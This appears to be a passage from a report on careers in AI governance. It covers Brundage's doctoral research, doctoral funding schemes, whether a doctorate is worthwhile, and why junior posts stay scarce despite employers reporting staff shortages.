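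*Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019) examined how responsible research and innovation, an existing approach, could improve the governance of AI. Practitioners judge a field by whether its members think ahead about consequences, involve outsiders, examine their own assumptions, and change course in response to good objections. Brundage reviewed AI governance up to that time and found it weak on all four counts. He also argued that because AI has so many uses, what developers publish and whether rivals cooperate are unusually important.

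In much of the thesis, Brundage tries out methods for thinking ahead. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler, a member of his supervisory committee, ran a workshop on possible futures for AI, and nine participants answered a survey before and after it. Eight described the AI community as mostly open about its research, and the ninth called it fully open. They disagreed about how open it should be in the future. Two wanted complete openness, four wanted the community to be mostly closed, and three fell in between. Nine people are too few to establish that experts agree about current norms but not about what should follow them, and Brundage suggested this only as a plausible hypothesis.

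Brundage's computer model of openness failed, and he never finished it. He and David Kristoffersson simulated a group of AI developers, each with a number for its capability, who shared research and then kept working. If developers at 10 and 20 share everything, each could end with 20, the leader's level, or with 30, the sum, depending on the rule. The sum is too high because they already know many of the same things. Brundage found little written on which rule was realistic, so he had to invent several. Capabilities often rose to implausible levels, and the program sometimes added a developer's own shared work back to its total. Building the model taught him how little anyone had worked out about what a rival gains from a published result. The same problem came up in 2019, when he was involved in OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse.

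Brundage did better with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Commentators were describing an AI arms race between the United States and China, and he asked which game they had in mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they will stop only if the rewards change. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable inspection might be enough to prevent a race. Brundage and two co-authors later developed this into advice on how AI developers could cooperate.

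The committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, and Arizona State awarded the degree in December 2019. By then Brundage was working at OpenAI, where he led policy research and later the AGI Readiness team. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates outside audits of the most advanced models and is working on standards for those audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

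Leung and Brundage got their first jobs in the field while they were still students. Their careers are therefore better evidence for the value of studying near the right institute while it was hiring than for the value of the degree itself. They are also among the most successful people in AI governance, and a typical graduate is unlikely to do as well.

### Choosing a discipline and finding a supervisor

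Hardly any universities have a department of AI governance, so students apply to departments in other disciplines and research the subject there. Most people in the field come from political science, law, economics, computer science and science policy. Brundage's team at OpenAI included people from all of these disciplines, as well as philosophy, when he wrote *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy* (Brundage, 2024).

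Students in different disciplines would write different theses on the same problem, such as whether a company should let anyone download a powerful model. A political scientist might study whether this helps rival states, and a lawyer might study who should pay when a user causes harm. An economist could ask whether companies would still spend money on safety if competitors could copy the result, and a computer scientist could test whether the model's safeguards survive modification. Someone in science policy might compare AI with biology, where researchers have long argued about publishing dangerous results. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, another Oxford dissertation, examines how AI researchers have tried new ways of sharing their work because they feared that open release would harm society.

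The choice matters after the degree too, because academics tend to hire people from their own discipline. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that academic funders also prefer research with "a clear disciplinary home", which FHI lacked. In its early years, its few researchers felt strong pressure to pay the bills by writing papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects. A student whose thesis falls between two departments may have similar difficulty finding a lectureship.

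In the United States, students usually join a programme first and choose a supervisor later, which is how Brundage could move from biofuels to AI. British applicants normally submit a research proposal and have to find a supervisor willing to take it on before they apply. The simplest way to find one is to look up who wrote the papers they admire and where those people teach. For example, Schiff, whose *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* appeared in 2026, is an assistant professor of political science at Purdue University in Indiana and co-directs a laboratory there on governance and responsible AI.

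Brundage put together a committee from several fields. Its chair, David Guston, worked on responsible innovation, and Joanna Bryson supplied expertise in AI. Brundage and Bryson had already written *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) together. A short joint paper is a good way to approach a possible supervisor, because each side learns what the other is like to work with before committing to several years.

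### Who pays

Most doctoral students rely on university or government funding that does not depend on working on AI. Specialist schemes are small, and several have closed, paused or become less generous.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched its doctoral scholarships for 2019–20, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then chose among those the departments recommended. Besides the money, scholars got a desk at FHI and could join its Research Scholars Programme. Open Philanthropy contributed $939,263 in February 2020 for new DPhil positions. FHI reports that its parent faculty at Oxford froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

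The Future of Life Institute's governance fellowship was narrower, covering only research on reducing risks in US-China relations over AI. The institute lists five governance fellows, at Oxford, Cambridge, King's College London, Johns Hopkins and the University of Southern Denmark. It also lists 15 fellows on its technical scheme, eight of whom joined in 2022 and only two in 2025. It took no applications for any fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and gave no date for reopening.

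The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* sets an unusual condition for the technical scheme. Fellows must give half their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to charity if within two years of finishing they join a company that is racing to build superhuman AI and not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, so the condition could affect many technical students.

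The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Students who applied in 2024 could get tuition and living costs for their whole doctorate, but the 2025 round offered benefits for at most three years and covered living costs only for exceptional candidates. At Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI awards its *DPhil Scholarships* to students their departments nominate. Georgetown University's *Ellison Scholars* describes a newer and broader scheme that pays for Oxford doctorates tied to projects at the Ellison Institute of Technology. One of the scheme's four themes is government innovation in the era of AI.

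| Scheme | Places | What students receive |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed) | Up to 8 for 2019–20; up to six for 2021–22 | Fees and at least £19,000 a year |
| Future of Life Institute, governance (paused) | 5 fellows listed, starting in 2025 and 2026 | Fees for five years, $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research costs |
| Future of Life Institute, technical (paused) | 15 fellows listed, starting from 2022 to 2025 | The same |
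| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 round | Not stated | Up to $40,000 a year for living costs for the best candidates, for at most three years |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Two for 2025–26 | Fees and a UKRI-rate stipend for at most three years |

Anyone planning to start in 2027 should apply for general funding first. An overseas student in Britain should check that an award covers the higher international fees, as the Oxford ethics scholarships do.

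### Whether to do one

Brundage favoured graduate degrees in his 2017 guide but gave credentials less weight in April 2024, while still running a team at OpenAI. He saw a degree as evidence of persistence and some skill, but wrote that no formal credential would assure him that a candidate would add value. He gave a lot of weight to a candidate's writing, which he called "the currency of AI policy". He also thought people should experiment with many different AI systems and learn at least a little coding, which, like writing, they can do without enrolling anywhere.

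80,000 Hours is more positive about degrees for US government careers. Its advisers say that senior government jobs often require or strongly prefer a policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD, and that such degrees let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. This is compatible with Brundage's view, since he was hiring researchers for a company. But it gives little reason to choose a doctorate, because a policy master's takes only one or two years. The advisers also think that industry or technical experience is often worth more in government than a generic policy background.

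A doctorate is most useful to people who want to be academics, and Brundage recommends universities to anyone whose plans depend on a deep scholarly understanding of one issue. A doctorate also helps some foreign applicants by qualifying them for the RAND posts that come with visa sponsorship.

Brundage suggests that anybody fairly serious about a doctorate should apply, because they can leave early and will still be better off than if they had never started. This is truer in the United States, where students who leave after the first two years often have a master's degree, than in Britain, where a student who leaves after two years of research may have only an unfinished thesis.

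The biggest worry about a doctorate is how long it takes. A student who began an American doctorate in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, would now be in the fifth year. Brundage warns that policy papers can be too early and abstract to help anyone decide, or arrive after the decision, and that a month's delay can matter. His own research shows how hard the timing is. In 2017 he helped run a workshop on malicious uses of AI. The participants expected faked media in general, but had not considered that people would use deepfake pornography to take revenge on someone they knew. Such pornography began to spread online shortly before their report came out in 2018.

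The usual reply is that doctoral training stays useful after the topic becomes dated. Leung's case studies of aerospace and cryptography are as accurate now as in 2019, and she went on to run technical work at an institute that tests AI models, although her thesis was on a different subject. Brundage learned from his failed model which questions about openness nobody had answered, shortly before he had to help decide what to release. AI may weaken this argument as it takes over routine tasks such as literature reviews, but choosing a good question and persuading officials to give interviews should remain useful for longer.

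Students can also reduce the risk themselves. A thesis on how an earlier export control succeeded or failed will go out of date more slowly than one on this year's models. Besides journal articles, Brundage recommends writing blog posts and workshop papers because they bring feedback sooner. They also give students work to show employers long before the thesis is finished. Someone with a job offer from GovAI or a similar institute should probably take it and apply for a doctorate later, but a student with a funded place and no job offer gives up much less by starting the doctorate.

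## Why junior posts stay scarce while employers report shortages

Most people who finish a fellowship or a doctorate want a salaried post, and employers say they badly need staff, but the applicants often don't fit the jobs. GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025. Yet in April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety training programmes, reported that adverts for non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applications, of which no more than five meet the core requirements.

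Those requirements explain much of the gap. Kairos and Constellation list strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Someone who has run a hospital department for ten years probably doesn't know enough about AI safety. A keen graduate may be unable to show general competence, because nobody has yet seen them manage anything. Flynn complained in 2017 that very few people could do the field's hardest research. Employers now report shortages in a wider range of jobs, but still mostly of people with experience.

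There is little evidence about governance employers. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek collected the posts and documents on hiring that she could find in late April 2026, covering roughly the previous three years. She concluded that there is "close to zero" public information about what governance organisations need. Her most comprehensive source was still Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance*, from 2023. Later studies mix governance with technical work. Żurek warned that she had been around AI safety for only four months and that she relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

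### Too few people to supervise beginners

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. It says the governance interviews were "fewer" but gives no number, so there were probably 11 at most. John Teichman, who conducted them all, describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

The interviewees complained most about a lack of senior people who can supervise others. Suppose an institute has two senior researchers, and each can supervise three beginners before the quality of the work falls. If a donor offers to pay for ten beginners, the institute can take only six. Its next hire will probably be someone who needs no supervision. That is sensible for the institute, but if every employer does the same, few beginners gain the experience they need to supervise others later.

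Governance programmes have had this problem too. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave an example in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *AI strategy career pipeline* (2023), an EA Forum post about how few ways into the field there were. MATS offered support to seven possible mentors in AI governance and strategy for summer 2023, and two agreed to take part. One took three people, and the other looked at the applicants and took nobody.

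Small employers feel the shortage of supervisors most. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, most of them at organisations with fewer than 50 people. The managers wanted staff who could take charge of a piece of work without much help. BlueDot's composite sketch of a "policy lead" describes someone who has worked directly with government, knows whom to approach there, and has a record of turning technical research into memos that officials can use. BlueDot recommends its own course at the end, but no 30-hour course could give someone that experience.

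Supervision does not explain every case. MATS also found larger, well-established organisations that clearly had room to grow but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

AI may make employers even less willing to train people. Some of MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. They had found that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it. Nobody has shown that policy work will change in the same way, but a think tank that uses AI for literature reviews and first drafts has less for an assistant to do and still needs someone who can tell when a draft is wrong.

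### Skills that beginners rarely have

80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they found hardest to hire (*Survey results*, 2025). They named people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. New graduates might well be European or speak Mandarin, but few have worked in policy and almost none could run an executive's office.

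The survey is more encouraging about how long it takes to become employable. Several respondents thought that one to three years spent building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs other than technical research. 80,000 Hours, which sent the results to job-seekers in a newsletter, did not say how many respondents gave each answer or how many worked on governance.

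Job adverts suggest that employers want experienced candidates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on their own hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Only 11 adverts stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. About 46% of the roles had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 6%, or about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers.

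That 6% is a rough estimate. The count treats a role as open to beginners if the title contains a word such as "intern", "junior" or "fellow", or if the advert asks for no more than two years' experience. GovAI's Research Fellow job would therefore count as entry-level, although it isn't. But nearly half of the roles had titles that didn't indicate the level, and some of those employers might consider a strong beginner. The sample also includes technical jobs.

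MATS's interviewees found that governance candidates most lacked policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Textbooks cover some of this, but people learn when to raise a proposal, or how to work with an official who disagrees with most of it, mainly by doing the job. MATS therefore recommends placing trainees inside congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them isolated policy projects. This favours a year-long placement through TechCongress or Horizon over a three-month project writing about Congress.

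Location narrows the choice further. Żurek points out that an employer working on American policy usually needs someone in Washington, and one working on EU policy probably needs someone in Brussels. Citizenship and clearance rules exclude more applicants, so an employer can receive 300 applications but only a handful from people who could legally and practically do the job.

Operations staff are scarce for a different reason. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as running programmes or recruiting researchers. An institute can hire an accountant who knows nothing about AI, but it wants a programme manager who understands the field well enough to decide which speakers to invite and which projects to drop. Żurek heard that for senior operations jobs, employers mostly find either committed juniors or experienced people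 with little commitment to the cause. These vacancies also delay other hiring. GovAI enlarged its operations team in 2025 so it could add up to 30 more staff over the following years.

Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. A commenter replied that the environmental movement has done this work for more than a century, and that labour, health and voter registration campaigns employ tens of thousands of people to do it. The commenter suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places. Żurek had already told another reader that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional community. That makes recruiting them slow, but not impossible. If three years' experience and a short course can prepare someone for most jobs,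 an organiser with 15 years' experience could probably learn the background too.

### Programmes that select researchers

Kairos and Constellation found only about seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 places, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026. Nearly nine in ten fellows would therefore be training in research.

Employers advertise for a much wider mix of skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) covers AI safety and security adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board's staff label each job with its most important skills, and they marked 43% of the jobs as needing research, 24% policy, 19% operations and 14% management. Fewer than half of the policy jobs (414 of 890) also had the research label.

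The contrast is greatest among leadership roles. Of the 349 Żurek found, only 8.6% had the research label, while more than half needed management and about a third needed policy. These figures are only a rough guide to the jobs that exist, because employers fill many posts, especially senior ones, without advertising on the board. A director of a research institute may also need to understand research even if the label is missing.

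People who would make good managers can therefore end up competing for research places just to enter the field. Those who don't get a place miss the contacts and references that fellows take to their next employer, while the programme tends to steer those who do towards research. Kairos and Constellation have seen a few research fellows move into other work but describe this as rare. There is still a reasonable case for choosing managers from among researchers, because someone who decides which projects to fund or stop has to understand them, but this case is weaker for event managers and press officers.

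Kairos and Constellation made this argument in a post announcing their own solution, the Generator Residency. They planned to host 15 to 30 residents from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents design and run a project, such as a conference or a recruitment system shared by several small organisations. The organisers hope most residents who want a job will find a full-time one within a year, so nobody can check the result before summer 2027.

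The research bias is probably smaller in governance than these totals suggest. Horizon and TechCongress choose people for government work, and GovAI now has an applied track. Żurek identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few of these programmes received more applications than they could use but still left places empty. Żurek thinks the programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. They may also misjudge applicants, since even the best assessment methods, she notes, predict job performance only moderately well.

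### Money from a few donors

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy all gave or promised money to GovAI in 2025. GovAI also received individual donations through two online platforms, but does not say how much came from each source. MATS credits the same three funders with supporting its programmes and staff, so two of the best-known ways into the field depend on the same few organisations. Żurek estimates that Coefficient Giving alone probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

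When a large donor disappears, several employers may have to cut back at the same time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. In May 2023, Peter Wildeford, then at Rethink Priorities, explained that the organization could not run a fellowship that year because of limited capacity and money, particularly after FTX's collapse. As a result, people looking for a first job that summer had fewer places to apply.

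A dominant donor also affects which jobs exist. Żurek reports that constraints on its public position keep Coefficient Giving from funding some broad groups of projects. Organisations that run such projects may struggle to find money elsewhere.

Kairos and Constellation write that money is not what limits growth: "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." GovAI's accounts partly support this, since it could not have almost doubled its spending in 2025 if it had been short of money. About 60% of that spending, roughly $7 million, went on staff costs, including fellows' pay.

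Junior posts stay scarce partly because too few people work in grant-making. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grant-makers working on AI safety worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them. Longview grew from four grant-makers to ten in a year, and Żurek suspects that funders could not grow much faster without choosing worse projects.

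Career advisers usually describe grant-making as a job for people who already know a field well, but funders sometimes hire beginners. Julian Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school, and it was his first full-time job in AI safety. Some people in the field worry that governance grant-makers have too little experience of advocacy. One grant-maker, who had also started young, told Żurek that campaigners learn less from experience than they seem to, because feedback on whether their work succeeded is slow and weak.

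For job-seekers, dependence on a few donors is mainly a risk to job security. Currently, it probably limits the number of jobs less than the shortage of supervisors does.

### A rough estimate of junior openings

Nobody publishes the number of junior governance jobs that open each year, but a rough estimate is the number of posts multiplied by the sum of the yearly growth and departure rates. The departure rate counts only people who leave the field, because someone who moves between institutes fills one vacancy and creates another.

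There were 489 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count, and this estimate treats each as one post. If the field grows by 25% and 10% of staff leave each year, employers fill 489 × 0.35, or about 171 posts a year. If a third of these are junior, there are about 57 junior openings a year, fewer than the 81 fellows GovAI alone had in 2025.

The 25% rate is slightly below the rate of about 30% in a later version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which is based on weak historical data. The other two rates are guesses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

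| Assumption | Low case | Junior openings | High case | Junior openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the field (489) | 400 | 47 | 1,000 | 117 |
| Yearly growth (25%) | None | 16 | 40% | 82 |
| Yearly departures (10%) | 5% | 49 | 20% | 73 |
| Junior share (a third) | 6% | 10 | 50% | 86 |

The estimate of junior openings depends most on the share of roles that are junior. Raising that share from 6%, the figure in *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, to 50% increases the estimate more than eightfold. A share of 50% is close to the highest that the snapshot's figures allow, since 46% of the roles had senior titles. The field's growth has the second-largest effect. If donors stopped increasing their grants and the field stayed the same size, employers would only replace people who left, and junior openings would fall from 57 to 16.

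This count of posts is probably too low, because the list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* leaves out RAND, IAPS, and most of the congressional offices, government departments and compliance teams where many beginners start. Some fellows are experienced and will compete for senior jobs or return to their previous jobs.

Even so, only one case in the table gives more junior openings than the roughly 100 fellows GovAI expected in 2026. If all the governance fellowships train about 500 people a year, the central estimate gives nearly nine fellows per junior opening, not counting applicants without a fellowship. GovAI's alumni do better than this partly because many go to employers the count doesn't include.

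### More fellowships or more permanent jobs

Stein-Perlman complained in a post that the routes into AI strategy and governance were weak and getting weaker. Rethink Priorities and two other organisations had no summer research programme in 2023, and there were as few job openings as ever. He partly blamed money and a shortage of mentors, but mostly blamed organisations that did not make beginners a priority. Leaders of two institutes that train and hire beginners discussed the problem in the comments on his post in May 2023.

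Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wanted more training programmes. GovAI ran two fellowships a year and had begun to offer one-year Research Scholar posts, but he said it was still "very very far" from meeting the need. He estimated that the summer fellowship accepted about 5% of applicants and expected that rate to fall. GovAI was already rejecting people who seemed really promising.

Wildeford was more enthusiastic about permanent jobs than fellowships. He thought the bigger bottleneck was what people do after a fellowship, and said MATS had the same problem. He did not oppose fellowships, and said Rethink Priorities could and would do both.

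Later events mostly support Wildeford's view. GovAI more than doubled its intake of fellows in 2025, while its research team grew by only six people. Garfinkel was right about the demand, since the acceptance rate is now below 1%. But training more people does not by itself create jobs for them, so the competition moves to a later stage.

Hiring more permanent staff has a drawback too, because few posts open after the first year. A hundred three-month fellowships provide about 25 years of full-time work, and at GovAI's current rates, the fellows' pay would cover roughly 25 junior salaries. An institute that hired 25 permanent staff instead would have 25 openings in the first year, then two or three a year if 10% of staff left annually. The fellowships would take a hundred new people every year but wouldn't give them lasting jobs.

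Junior posts that last two years are a sensible compromise. The same money would keep 25 people employed and open 12 or 13 places a year. Two years is also long enough to meet the experience requirement for an analyst's job at a think tank like CSET. But the institute would have to supervise the new staff more closely than it supervises fellows.

Another commenter, Marcel D, thought that institutes worried too much about supervision. Marcel D had done at least four unpaid internships that had little to do with AI governance and brought few career benefits, and would gladly have taken one in the field with almost no mentoring. Marcel D suggested that people could comment on one another's work instead, and had an idea for a scheme that might support more than 15 interns and junior researchers with less than one full-time experienced researcher overseeing them.

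A scheme like that would be cheap enough to be worth trying, but the interns would probably not get strong references. Employers told MATS they rely on assessments from people who have worked closely with a candidate, and one supervisor with 15 interns could not say much about each of them. The interns would still gain knowledge and a writing sample.

### Hiring people they already know

MATS found that employers value having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, more than degrees, interviews or publications. Teichman links this to the shortage of supervisors. An organisation with little time to correct a bad hire will prefer a candidate whose work it has already seen. Żurek came to a similar conclusion about operations and field-building jobs, where personal connections seem to be the most promising way in.

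Hiring through referrals is hard on outsiders. *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table*, by a job-seeker who had applied for a design post at an AI safety organisation, accuses effective altruism of cronyism. It argues that about 70% of the movement is male and three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender, so referrals create a closed loop of mostly men.

Those two figures do not quite support the conclusion. Suppose 700 men and 300 women each recommend one person. The men recommend 525 men and the women recommend 75, so 60% of the recommendations go to men, down from the 70% the movement began with. Repeating the process would bring the share closer to half. Referrals could still slow the change if the people who apply without one are more evenly split between men and women. The stronger objection is that people who know nobody in the field get no referral, whatever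 their gender. A commenter on Żurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, especially Britain. People elsewhere have fewer chances to meet anyone who could recommend them.

A contributor to *Siao Si's quick takes*, an EA Forum discussion, defends referrals and says they may help an applicant past the first written stage but do not count when employers assess work trials and interviews. Most referrals are also weak, because the referrer has often had a single conversation with the candidate and thinks they have perhaps a 5–10% chance of getting the job. The contributor admits that a hiring manager might be slightly biased and keep a referred candidate in the process too long.

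Most people fail at the first stage, however. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the employer has time to give 50 of them a work test. If 20 applicants have referrals and all of them get the test, the other 480 compete for 30 places, and about one in 16 gets one. The referral would be a large advantage even if every later stage were fair.

Employers could share the useful information in recommendations more widely. Some people MATS interviewed wanted fellowship mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, so that employers could compare fellows from different mentors. Żurek suggests that programmes tell strong applicants when they were rejected only for lack of space, and invite applicants whom other programmes narrowly rejected straight to the second round. That would help people who have done well on a test but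 have no friends in the field.

Applicants without contacts can also make their work easier for strangers to judge. The leaders who responded to 80,000 Hours strongly recommended publishing projects, blog posts and comments, because employers need evidence that someone can do the job. They also recommended going to events, particularly in Washington. Applicants who live far away will depend more on published work and on employers who set a work test early.
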